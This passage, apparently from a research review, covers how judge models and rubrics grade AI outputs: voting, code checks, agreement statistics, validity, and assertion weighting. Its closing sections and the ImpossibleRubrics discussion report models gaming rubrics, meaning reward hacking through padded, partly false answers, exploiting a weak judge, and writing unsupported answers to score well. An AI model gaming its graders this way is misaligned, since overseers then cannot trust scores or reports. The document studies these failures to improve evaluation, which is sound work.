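If votes are independent and each is correct with probability *p* = 0.8, the majority is correct with probability about 0.90 for three votes and 0.98 for nine. For *p* = 0.4, the probability falls to 0.35 with three votes and 0.27 with nine. Voting makes the judge more consistent, including on items it usually gets wrong.

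The RuVerBench results fit this pattern. Most of the improvement came within three to five votes. On coding logs, five votes raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 4.3 points, but on research reports no model gained more than 1.2 points with any number of votes. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points on coding logs with three votes and lost 3.6 with nine. It was wrong more often than right on 19.8% of the coding-log items, and on those items more votes tended to make the majority verdict wrong.

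Voting over repeated runs of one judge also does little if its verdicts rarely change. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 responses five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the rubric items. Voting across different models can help more, since the errors of three leading models on RuVerBench overlapped by only 16% to 21%.

### When to use code instead

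In *VAmoS Part Deux*, language models graded assertions with precise expected answers about as accurately as code did. A program and each of two language models separately marked the same 744 checks on 97 calls in which an AI agent helps customers with utility bills. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the program on 737 checks (99.1%), and GPT-5.6 Luna agreed on 736. The researchers reviewed the 15 disagreements and found that the model was right in 7 and the program in 8.

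Fifteen cases are too few to show which method is more accurate, and both could have made the same mistake on checks where they agreed. The kinds of error are more informative. All the program's mistakes came from interpreting speech, where a caller or agent may say "sixty-five fifty-two" for $65.52. The program sometimes mistook a postal code for a quantity or confused the number of payments with the number of months. The models sometimes missed evidence or gave a verdict that contradicted the evidence they had just quoted.

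The two methods agreed on all 151 checks of whether the agent had used a required tool, a forbidden tool, or an account tool before verifying the caller. A program is the better choice for these checks because the system records each tool use in a fixed format that needs no interpretation.

The model's overall verdict matched the program's on 76 of 88 calls when the model judged more general written assertions, and on 85 when it had explicit checks and the same evidence as the program. Both the wording and the evidence changed, so either could explain the improvement.

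Many rubric items cannot become code. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, an editor model tried to match each of 75 parts of broad rubrics to one of four ready-made programs and matched none. A converter has a better chance of writing a working check once it has worked out an expected answer, but the program still has to find the corresponding value in the response.

When a response gives a numerical answer in ordinary prose, it makes sense to have a language model find the number and a program compare it with the expected one. In the main *VAmoS* test, a language model did both, and an audit found that misapplying a tolerance was the second most common cause of wrongly failed calls.

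For the distributor's total, the model would return the figure, its unit and the sentence it came from. If the response gives the total as "about £0.28 million a year", the program converts this to £280,000 and subtracts £275,000. The difference is exactly £5,000, so the program has to accept differences up to and including the margin. If whoever writes the program uses "less than" instead, the program will reject this correct answer every time.

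## Does rewriting make graders agree, and agree with experts?

A program that rejects "about £0.28 million" because of a misplaced "less than" will reject it every time. A second program with the same mistake will agree with the first on every response, but both will disagree with the expert, who would accept the answer.

Studies of grading use "agreement" for three different measures. A grader's agreement with itself is how often it gives the same verdict when it marks the same response again. Agreement among graders is how often different people or models give the same verdict to the same response. Agreement with experts is how often a grader's verdict matches that of someone who knows the subject. Of the three, this last is the best guide to validity, although experts can be wrong and often disagree with each other.

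There is moderately good evidence that rewriting makes models agree with each other, but much weaker evidence that it brings them closer to experts. No study has tested whether models agree more with experts on items that a converter turned into checks against source data.

### Consistent verdicts for inconsistent reasons

Many judge models are already almost perfectly consistent when they regrade the same text, so rewriting can do little to improve that consistency. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested four models by having them grade 320 AI-written performance reviews and career statements 90 times each, with the randomness setting at zero. On average, a model gave the same verdict more than 99% of the time.

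Self-agreement was high even on vague questions. For the career statements, it was 99.99% on subjective questions, such as whether the tone was motivational, and 99.30% on objective ones, such as whether the text stayed within the word limit. A judge that always gives the same answer to a vague question is applying one interpretation, which may not be the author's.

The models' stated reasons were much less stable. When asked whether a performance review had 200 words or fewer, a model might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another, and pass the review both times. On average, only 19% of a model's runs gave the most common reason for its verdict on this question, compared with 99% when the question was whether the review contained a specific phrase about areas for growth. A program should therefore do any counting, especially when a response is close to the limit.

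Self-agreement can be lower on graded scales. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, GPT-6 Luna scored news summaries from 1 to 5, and its score for the same summary changed between runs 24.6% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5's score changed 2.2% of the time.

### Why high agreement on a finished rubric is not enough

In *SWE Atlas*, three models each made the same 1,306 rubric judgments, and κ between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.84. *SWE Atlas* attributes this agreement to the rubric's design, because each item tests one thing and includes the information needed to mark it. That may be right, but the study did not test a version of the rubric without those qualities.

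Shaik and colleagues report κ of 0.58 to 0.77 between pairs of their judges and the full panel of three. Each pair is part of the panel, so this partly compares the judges' verdicts with themselves. People also agree well on specific criteria, with κ of 0.82 in BankerVerifierBench and 0.81 in RuVerBench, but those studies did not compare the criteria with vaguer versions either.

Graders may agree closely on a finished rubric because they are strong models, because the responses are obviously good or bad, or because its writers removed the items that were hard to grade. A study can show that rewriting raised agreement only if the same graders mark the same responses with both the original and the rewritten items.

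A good test also needs a control, because almost any edit that adds examples might help. The experts also have to mark responses against the original question. If they mark against "gives a total annual benefit of £275,000", they will agree with the judge about whether the figure is there, even if they think the assertion tests the wrong thing.

For items with an expected answer, the closest evidence is Lin's experiment, in which the same judges agreed with each other much more when they had the official answer. No people marked the answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the judges also agreed more with experts.

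### A before-and-after test with a control

*Agreement Without Alignment* is the most careful test of rewriting so far. It examines whether clarifying the parts of a rubric that judges disagree about makes them agree more with each other, and whether it also makes them agree more with people.

They used three data sets that people had already graded:

- **SummEval:** 400 news summaries, which experts scored from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as coherence.
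- **HealthBench:** 1,000 examples from medical conversations, for which physicians decided whether a response met a criterion.
- **USR:** 360 replies from conversations, which annotators scored on six qualities, such as whether the reply was engaging.

The five judges were three Claude models from Anthropic and one small model each from OpenAI and Google. The procedure had five steps:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into separate clauses. HealthBench already had 34 separate criteria.
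2. The judges marked a fifth of the material against every clause.
3. The researchers calculated how often pairs of judges gave different verdicts on each clause. They selected the most contested clauses, up to five for each quality and never more than half of them.
4. The editor rewrote each selected clause once, using the responses that had split the judges and the reasons the judges gave. Some clauses also gained examples of responses that all five judges had passed or failed.
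5. The judges scored the remaining material with the original rubric and with the edited one.

Neither the selection nor the rewriting of clauses used human marks. The editor rewrote 23 clauses that the procedure had selected. For the control, it followed the same instructions to rewrite 23 clauses chosen at random from the rest.

The researchers fixed their hypotheses and tests in a version-controlled file before they collected the main results, although they did not use an outside registry. They decided in advance to count a rise in α as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The table shows the nine main comparisons, with those intervals in brackets:

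| Comparison | SummEval | HealthBench | USR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among judges (α): edited rubric minus original | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) |
| Agreement among judges (α): edited rubric minus control | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) |
| Agreement with people: edited rubric minus original | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

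The last row uses a different measure for each data set, so its figures cannot be compared with each other. For SummEval, the measure is Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two graders put every pair of responses in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated.

On SummEval, the judges clearly agreed more with each other after the edits. Editing the control clauses made almost no difference, so the improvement came from choosing the contested clauses to edit. But the judges came no closer to the experts. The interval for that result rules out a large improvement, but not a small change in either direction.

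On USR, agreement among the judges rose by 0.027. The interval excluded zero, but the rise was smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had required. On HealthBench, agreement among the judges did not detectably change. Agreement with physicians fell slightly, but the fall was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for running nine tests.

On all three data sets, agreement with people was slightly higher after editing the control clauses than after editing the contested ones. This is weak evidence that the edits that help judges agree with each other are not the ones that bring them closer to people, since the differences were between 0.007 and 0.022 and chance could explain each of them.

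Some judges also became less consistent with themselves after the edits. On SummEval, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its score between runs 11.3% of the time with the edited rubric, up from 8.6% with the original, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so 9.2% of the time, up from 6.2%.

### How judges can agree on the wrong reading

Disagreement among the judges shows the editor that a clause has more than one reading, but not which reading the human graders had in mind. The editor has to choose one, and the rewritten clause then leads all the judges to that reading.

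An editor that sees how the three graders split over the £375,000 response to the distributor task might rewrite "Is the calculation correct?" as "Are the sums and multiplications correct?" All three graders would then agree that the response passes, but an expert who cares about the total would disagree.

Source data only partly solve this problem. They can show a converter that the correct total is £275,000, but not whether the item's author wanted to test the total, the method or the arithmetic. *Agreement Without Alignment* recommends using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human marks or the original instructions to decide what those clauses mean. Asking the item's author is simpler if they are available.

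The experiment is a limited guide to rewriting items with source data. Some qualities, such as whether a summary is consistent with the article, depend on a source text, but none of the three data sets involves checking calculations against data. The experiment also didn't test grading clauses with programs, because the editor matched no clause to a program.

The HealthBench result is weaker than it looks, because the edited criteria applied to only 120 of the 799 test cases. The editor and three of the five judges were also all Claude models, so the editor may have favoured wording that those judges read the same way.

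### Which edits bring models closer to people

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested several kinds of rubric edit on the grading of school essays and responses to written instructions. They gave the edited rubrics only to the judge models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The human graders used the original rubrics, so a rise in agreement means the models' marks moved closer to the existing human marks.

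The table shows Kendall's τ between each model and the human graders for one essay quality and for the instruction task:

| Task and judge | All criteria in one call | One call per criterion | One call per criterion, with examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice in essays, GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| Word choice in essays, Llama | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Following instructions, GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
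| Following instructions, Llama | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

Grading each criterion in its own call made a large difference on the instruction task. When the models answered all the questions in one call, they strongly favored "yes". Examples and context helped GPT-4o with the essays but made Llama slightly worse on word choice. The examples for the instruction task came from other instructions with different questions, which may be why they added little.

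Splitting a broad judgment into narrower ones did not reliably help. On the instruction task, GPT-4o had a τ of 0.536 when it gave one overall score from 1 to 5, and 0.464 when it answered yes/no questions in separate calls. These figures are not fully comparable, because Huynh and colleagues measured each set of scores against human marks of the same type. They suggest that counting every question equally loses information about which requirements matter most.

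They also found that the models usually agreed more with people on cases where the people agreed with each other. Some of the disagreement between a judge and an expert may therefore come from the response or the question, and a new judge would not remove that disagreement.

In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared short examples with longer, model-written explanations. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks, and nine annotators marked 303 AI-written reports against them. The researchers measured agreement between the judge and the annotators with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each possible verdict.

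Adding a few examples in brackets to each criterion raised macro F1 for met/not met verdicts by 0.01 to 0.03, depending on which AI system wrote the reports. One criterion requires a report to cover at least five areas of society and lists examples including mental health, politics and the economy.

When a language model expanded or rephrased the criteria, macro F1 fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, not much better than the score of about 0.5 that coin tosses would get if half the criteria were met. Sharma and colleagues think the longer versions drifted from the original meaning and changed the emphasis.

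Not every rewrite by a model does harm. *Agreement Without Alignment* also tested a single rewrite of each whole rubric, with instructions not to add requirements, and this changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on all three data sets. The studies used different models and tasks, so the instruction may not explain why their results differ, but it is still sensible to give it to a converter.

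Adding a number from the source data narrows the item to one answer, whereas adding a longer explanation of "thorough" gives the judge more words to interpret. Sharma and colleagues did not test rewrites that only added an expected answer, so it is still unknown whether this difference makes conversion safer.

Their results also support true/false verdicts. When they dropped the "partially satisfied" option and counted those cases as failures, macro F1 rose from 0.53–0.57 to 0.72–0.76. Part of that rise is automatic, because guessing scores higher with two options than with three.

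Negative wording can cause errors of its own. A response meets one HealthBench criterion only if it does not ask the user follow-up questions. In a preliminary check for *Agreement Without Alignment*, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response consisting of follow-up questions should fail, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. A converter can reduce this risk by stating exactly which verdict to return in each case.

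### When the original rubric does best

At the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of grading with a model:

- **Original rubric:** the model receives the whole rubric and gives a score in one call.
- **List of items:** the model gives a yes/no verdict on each required element in a separate call, and the score is the total.
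- **Decomposition:** another model breaks the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria.
- **Refined rubric:** another model rewrites the rubric with detailed rules, examples and a role for the grader.
- **Automatic tuning:** software adjusts the instructions to reduce errors on artificial examples.

They tested these methods on student essays, attempts to make AI systems behave harmfully, written answers about biology, and AI agents' attempts to order DNA. The table shows the average gap between GPT-4.1's score and the experts' score, as a share of the full scale, so lower is better:

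| Material | Original rubric | List of items | Decomposition | Refined rubric | Automatic tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.134 | not tested | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Harmful behaviour | 0.098 | not tested | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 | not tested | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| DNA orders | 0.038 | 0.086 | not tested | 0.133 | 0.188 |

The original rubric was best or nearly best on all four. The refined rubric did well on essays but very badly on harmful behaviour, where four of the five models tested had an error of 0.436 or 0.437. This suggests that the refined rubric pushed them towards the same wrong scores.

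The list of items is the method most like a set of true/false assertions. On the biology answers, it reduced the error for three smaller models, most clearly for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. It did not help GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o, and on the DNA orders it increased the error for all five models. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models may have trouble with many criteria in one call.

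The experts had already written specific scoring guides for the biology questions, so the list changed how the model applied the criteria more than what the criteria required. The study therefore provides little evidence about the effect of replacing a vague item with a precise one. It does show that adding structure is not enough to improve grading. All five models are also much weaker than the best now available, which may need less help with long rubrics.

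### When models agree with each other but not with people

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured how far agreement among models reflects agreement with people. In one part of the study, five models and three people graded 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages on three qualities. The researchers treated two of them as subjective, namely whether the language was acceptable and whether the answer contained made-up information. The third, task quality, depended on requirements that graders could verify.

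The table shows the average correlation between pairs of graders:

| Quality | Two models | Two people | A model and a person | Model–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Made-up information | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the two subjective qualities, the models agreed with each other about as much as people did with each other, but they agreed much less with people. The models seem to share a standard that differs from the human one. Adding more models to a panel does not fix this, because the panel's average moves towards their shared standard. On task quality, most of the gap between models and people disappeared, even though the same models and people graded the same answers.

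This result is encouraging for conversion, which tries to make items verifiable, because it suggests that models can more easily grade verifiable items as people do. But it compares two different qualities, task quality and acceptable language, rather than two versions of one item. It therefore does not show that making an item about language verifiable would bring the models closer to what people meant by it.

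The choice of comparison can also make a judge look better than it is. An average of three people's scores is less noisy than one person's, so it is easier to match. On task quality, comparing each model with the average of all three people would have raised the correlation from 0.418 to 0.519, making the models seem to agree with people better than people agree with each other. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this by comparing models and people with the same reference.

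A study of legal reasoning, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), found an even wider gap. When scoring how comprehensive an analysis was, three judge models agreed with one another at α = 0.41, while three human annotators agreed at only 0.09. Each model's scores correlated with the annotators' average at just 0.16 to 0.33, though the low human agreement limits how high that correlation could be. Even so, the models and the annotators all ranked the study's three experimental settings in the same order. Judge models can therefore be good enough to compare AI systems but too unreliable to mark an individual answer.

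When experts disagree, a model can agree with them more than they agree with each other. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), the average κ between a judge model and an expert was 0.59 for one model and 0.55 for another, compared with 0.48 between two experts. The researchers do not conclude that the models are better than the experts. Agreement between the experts fell below the minimum levels set in advance, so the researchers had no firm standard for judging whether either model was adequate.

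### An approved rubric and an exact program

People may approve a rubric and still give different scores from a judge that uses it. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) automatically turned instructors' solutions to business school cases into checklists. For a subset of questions, three trained annotators each wrote their own rubric and graded the responses before seeing the automatic rubric or its scores. They endorsed every automatic rubric they judged, but the automatic scores correlated with theirs at only 0.54.

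An expert's approval of the assertions does not replace a comparison of scores. Approving a checklist is easier than writing one, and each item may be reasonable while the list as a whole omits something or gives too much weight to details. Reviewers may anchor on a model's draft, which is partly why Sharma and colleagues had people write all their criteria from scratch. Errors by the judge or inconsistent marking by the annotators could also have lowered the correlation.

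Precise rules can also disagree with people for trivial reasons. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) describes a program that checks AI-written explanations of credit card recommendations and always gives the same verdict on the same explanation. One of its rules requires every number the AI system lists for a claim to match a number in the source data character for character.

Three people checked by hand whether 25 of the claims used only names and numbers that appeared in the evidence. Twenty-four claims had a majority verdict, which matched the program's verdict on 12 of them, about what chance would produce (κ = 0.02). The people agreed moderately with each other (Fleiss' κ = 0.48).

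The program rejected four claims that all three people accepted, mainly because of differences in number format, such as 2400.0 in the claim and 2400.00 in the data. Even if it had accepted all four, it would have matched the majority on only 16 of the 24. The program also made the opposite error when the text contained an unsupported phrase that the AI system had not listed for checking.

Twenty-four claims are too few for a precise estimate. In a separate test of another rule, the majority agreed with the program on 88% of 25 claims. But a program that looks for the distributor's total as "275,000" would miss "£275k", which is the same kind of number-format error.

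### How κ misleads when almost everything passes

A before-and-after comparison can also mislead because κ can be low when almost every verdict is the same, even if graders usually agree. This happened with the hospital checklist. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judge models agreed more than 90% of the time on whether research plans were free of ethical problems, but κ was below 0.25.

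In a more extreme example from Shergadwala, a judge's repeated verdicts on whether a headline began with an active verb agreed 99.80% of the time, yet Fleiss' κ was 0.523. Gwet's AC1, another agreement statistic, was 0.996.

AC1 has the same form as κ but estimates chance agreement differently. For a pass/fail item, if *q* is the share of all verdicts that are passes, then:

chance agreement = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

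This is small when nearly everything passes, whereas κ's estimate of chance agreement is then close to 1. Suppose two graders mark 1,000 responses, with either of these results:

| | Both graders fail a few responses | One grader passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 997 | 998 |
| Only one passes | 2 | 2 |
| Both fail | 1 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.50 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

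In the left-hand column, each grader fails two responses, but they agree on only one failure, so κ is 0.50. This value is very unstable, because κ would rise to about 0.80 if one grader changed a single verdict so that they agreed on a second failure.

Shergadwala treats the low κ as a statistical artefact and prefers AC1, which is reasonable for measuring a judge's agreement with itself. But AC1 is just as high in the right-hand column, where one grader never fails any response and so can't identify bad ones. If an assertion is meant to catch a wrong total, agreement on the failures matters more than agreement on the many correct responses.

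Rewriting can also change κ without changing how often graders agree, because a precise assertion often has a different pass rate from the vague item it replaces. Suppose two graders agree on 90% of responses both before and after the rewrite. If each passes 90% of responses before it and 50% after it, κ rises from 0.44 to 0.80. Reporting only κ would make this look like a large improvement. Reporting raw agreement, the pass rate, and the number of responses that both graders failed, for each version of the item, would show what had changed.

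## How rewriting can change what the rubric measures

A changed pass rate may mean that an assertion measures something different from the question it replaced. In the three-grader example, one grader gave half a mark to a response that used a sound method but misread one input. If the rewritten item requires a total annual benefit of £275,000, that response gets no marks. The graders will agree more often, but whether the new score is better depends on what the item's author wanted to know.

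### Two threats to validity

Test theorists call the quality a test is meant to measure its construct. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, names two main threats to measuring it well. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out part of the quality. Construct-irrelevant variance means something unrelated to the quality affects the scores.

Rewriting a rubric can leave out qualities it should measure or make the score depend on irrelevant ones. If the sheet for the distributor task checks only three figures, it doesn't measure whether management could act on the advice. If a program accepts only "275,000" and rejects "£275k", number formatting affects the score. Either problem can occur without lowering reliability.

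Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that no list of criteria drawn up in advance can capture everything an expert uses to judge complex work. An expert may not realise that a quality matters until they see it in a particular essay. Strengths and weaknesses also interact, so an essay can do well on every listed criterion and still be mediocre overall. If he is right, rewriting can make a rubric worse, because a vague item such as "Is the analysis insightful?" lets the expert consider qualities that a list of assertions omits.

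The usual reply is that unstated judgment is hard to contest or repeat. A student can point to the line that gives £275,000, but cannot easily dispute a marker's overall impression, and a second marker cannot reproduce it. Rao and Callison-Burch similarly note that their grading software cannot guarantee that the criteria match the quality of interest, but that people can audit explicit criteria.

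Sadler's objection matters more for some tasks than for others. The assertion about the distributor's total covers almost everything an expert would use to check it, but assertions about a strategy report would leave out much of what an expert uses to judge it. Experts can also make their judgment easier to contest by giving an overall grade first and then writing down their reasons.

### Dropping or replacing what is hard to check

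If a converter cannot find an expected answer for an item, it may drop the item. The distributor's sheet would then lose "Would the explanation persuade the management team?", and the score would depend only on the figures.

This loss is easy to miss because agreement tends to improve. *AgentIF-OneDay* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 104 everyday tasks. Its best judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with human annotators on 80.1% of 171 criteria. The disagreements often came from different readings of abstract terms such as "conciseness", "relative completeness" and "design sense". Removing the criteria that use those terms would probably raise agreement, but the benchmark would no longer test whether a presentation is well designed.

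A converter can also replace the task itself with one that is easier to check. *AgentIF-OneDay* includes some model-generated tasks, which must have a clear, measurable answer. The researchers discard a vague requirement such as "Analyze market trends" or change it to something like "Calculate the year-over-year growth rate".

A growth rate is only one input to a market analysis. An agent can calculate it correctly without noticing that one customer accounts for all the growth, or that a competitor has just halved its prices. Grading the growth rate instead of the analysis is reasonable for a benchmark that needs many checkable tasks, as long as nobody treats the scores as a measure of market analysis. It would be unfair in an exam that students have already taken, because they answered the original question.

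The same rules also replace "last week" with fixed dates, which is harmless because the work stays the same.

### A correct number from a bad method

Under the same rules, the score depends only on final results, not on intermediate actions such as visiting a website. An agent that guesses a figure correctly therefore gets the same mark as one that looked it up. This is sensible when only the result matters, but not when the grader wants to know whether the agent would succeed on the next task.

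In the distributor task, a response could reach the correct total of £275,000 by an invalid method. It could calculate the annual cost of financing the remaining £3.75 million of inventory, which is £375,000, and wrongly count this as a saving. Forecasting will deliver only three of the five points in management's delivery target, so the response could then subtract £50,000 for each missing point. The response would pass the assertion about the total, although neither step measures a benefit.

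Separate assertions for the £125,000 inventory saving and the £150,000 of extra revenue would catch it. They check more of the method but may also reject a sound response that reaches the total by another route.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test of rubrics, deliberately includes reasoning tasks in which a correct conclusion may hide invented steps, contradictions or missed instructions. A grader who checks only the conclusion cannot reliably tell the better response from the worse one.

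### When the converter's reading replaces the expert's

In one task from RubricBench, a user asks "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The expert-written rubric requires a response to notice this, avoid guessing, and ask for the missing information. A model-written rubric for the same question checks the arithmetic under whatever rate the response assumes, so a response that assumes 3% passes and one that asks for the rate fails.

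Unlike a wrong expected answer, this error can't be found by redoing the calculation. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic correctly, but the expert wanted to check whether the response said that the question could not be answered yet.

Access to source data does not prevent the problem. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 169 tasks whose supplied documents cannot support the required conclusion. One task is to give the probability, as a single percentage, that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials of prevention and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients, so an honest response has to explain that they give no basis for a percentage.

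A Claude Sonnet model read the documents and wrote a 100-point rubric that gave up to 20 points for the answer 0.0%, on the grounds that there were no trials. This treated missing evidence as evidence of no effect. A response that gave 0.0% scored 100, while an honest one scored 36.

Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of these tasks. Depending on the model, 8% to 26% of the rubrics gave an unsupported answer at least as many points as an honest one. A model given the rubric wrote the unsupported answers to score well on it, so the flaws would probably do less harm with ordinary respondents.

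The percentages are also rough, because they depend on how the responses are checked for unsupported claims. On 45 harder tasks, Qin and colleagues kept one model's rubrics, the responses and the scores the same, and changed only how another model did this check. The share of rubrics counted as exploited ranged from 33% to 76%.

Rubrics based on a careful description of what the evidence does and does not support had no such failures on the 45 tasks. A converter therefore needs to be able to record "the data cannot settle this" as an expected answer. Otherwise, it may invent a value because it has to supply one.

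Different models may also interpret the same item differently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, cites a finding that a model's rubrics are consistent with each other but differ considerably from those of other models. Converting the same items with a second model could reveal some of these differences.

### How splitting an item changes its weight

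The total score can be misleading even if every assertion on a sheet is sound. Suppose a sheet for a business report has four equally weighted items: calculation, method, interpretation and clarity. The report should contain nine figures, so the converter splits the calculation item into nine assertions. It writes one assertion for each of the other three items, for a total of twelve.

Report A gets every figure right but fails on method, interpretation and clarity. Report B gets five figures right and passes the other three items. The original calculation item requires every figure to be right, so Report B fails it.

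| Scoring method | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Four original items, equally weighted | 25% | 75% |
| Twelve assertions, equally weighted | 75% | 67% |
| Nine calculation assertions share the weight of one item | 25% | 89% |

With twelve equally weighted assertions, the ranking flips. Report A fails three and Report B fails four, so A scores higher. Calculation now makes up three-quarters of the score only because the report has many figures, although nobody decided that it should.

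Giving the nine assertions the combined weight of one item restores the ranking. Report B scores higher than it originally did because it gets partial credit for its five correct figures. If the author wants calculation to be all or nothing, the item should count only when all nine assertions pass, which restores the original scores of 25% and 75%.

If several criteria overlap, a simple total counts the same strength or weakness more than once. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, address this by estimating how correlated the verdicts on different criteria are and giving less weight to criteria with more correlated verdicts. In a test on 350 pairs of responses, GPT-4o chose the better response 73.3% of the time with these weights, 72.4% with weights that a model chose, and 70.0% with equal weights.

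That method is useful when nobody has set any weights, but it would not recover the ones on the original sheet. Suppose the verdicts on any two of the nine calculation assertions have a correlation of 0.5, the other three items are independent, and all verdicts vary equally. Relative to a single independent item, the combined weight of the nine would be:

9 / √(1 + 8 × 0.5) ≈ 4.0

Report A would score 57% and Report B 75%. The ranking is right again, but calculation still makes up more than half of the score. When the original sheet has weights, keeping them is simpler and more faithful.

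Counting assertions can also hide the failure of an essential one. In a RubricBench task about a screenplay, the rubric required the name of a real National Football League quarterback. Both responses failed that requirement. The judge noted this, then chose one because it met four of the five items. The scoring rule should specify what happens when a response fails an essential item.

### What happens when a model writes the whole rubric

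RubricBench also provides a direct measure of how much a poor rubric can mislead a grader. It contains 1,147 pairs of responses with a record of which one people preferred. For each task, experts wrote a short list of yes/no items from the instructions alone, without seeing the responses. Zhang and colleagues then had two people judge 100 of the pairs using the experts' rubrics and using rubrics by Gemini. Gemini judged the same pairs:

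| Grader | Expert-written rubrics | Gemini-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% correct | 61% correct |
| Gemini | 83% correct | 54% correct |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Changing the rubric lowered the human graders' accuracy by 31 points, while replacing them with Gemini lowered accuracy by only 9 points when the rubric was good. Careful grading therefore could not make up for a rubric with the wrong criteria.

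The gap is probably smaller on ordinary work, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs for their difficulty. In many of them, the worse response is much longer, better formatted or more confident. The sample of 100 pairs is small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

The models mainly failed at choosing what to check. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the experts' items, and most of the items they produced matched nothing in the experts' rubrics. The models also wrote more items that were strict but unnecessary, such as requiring a particular software library the user had not asked for.

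Such a rubric can be worse than none. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55.6% to 42.9% when it wrote its own rubrics from the question alone. In RubricBench, however, all seven judge models became more accurate when they wrote their own rubrics, by between 1.6 and 19 points. Expert-written rubrics added another 22 to 28 points.

Rewriting an expert's item should avoid much of this problem, because the expert has already decided what to check. RubricBench hints that this helps. CheckEval, which starts from criteria people chose, recovered 54% of the experts' items, more than any of the other four methods. But it did not produce the most accurate judgments, perhaps because 69% of its own items still matched none of the experts' items.

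RubricBench did not test rewriting individual items, so its 31-point gap is not an estimate of the harm a converter does. But a converter has to interpret the item, so it could make the same mistake as the model that checked the arithmetic in the savings question.

### Gaming the assertions

A rubric that works well on existing responses may work less well once developers use its scores as a target. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding responses that score well, which makes high-scoring patterns more common. A developer can also generate many responses and keep the highest-scoring one. Both methods favour responses that satisfy the letter of the assertions, whether or not the responses are good, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

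*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of rubrics that accept responses containing errors. The first, for a question about the capital of France, checks only whether the response names Paris, so a response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The second requires a definition of convergence but does not say what a correct one contains, so a wrong definition passes.

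In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when training continues on such scores. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric, and then used three leading models as judges to compare the trained model with the original.

In one of the medical tests, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality.

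A likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Less than 9% was for avoiding faults or for claims whose truth the judge had to check. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that listing what an answer should contain is far easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong.

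The evidence is limited because the judges that worked without rubrics were also models, and may share preferences that people do not have. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one model for each set-up and did not test whether rubrics with more penalties would have prevented the decline.

Separately, training with a weak judge can teach a model to exploit the judge's mistakes. When the much weaker GPT-4o-mini graded the medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the three leading judges unanimously rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

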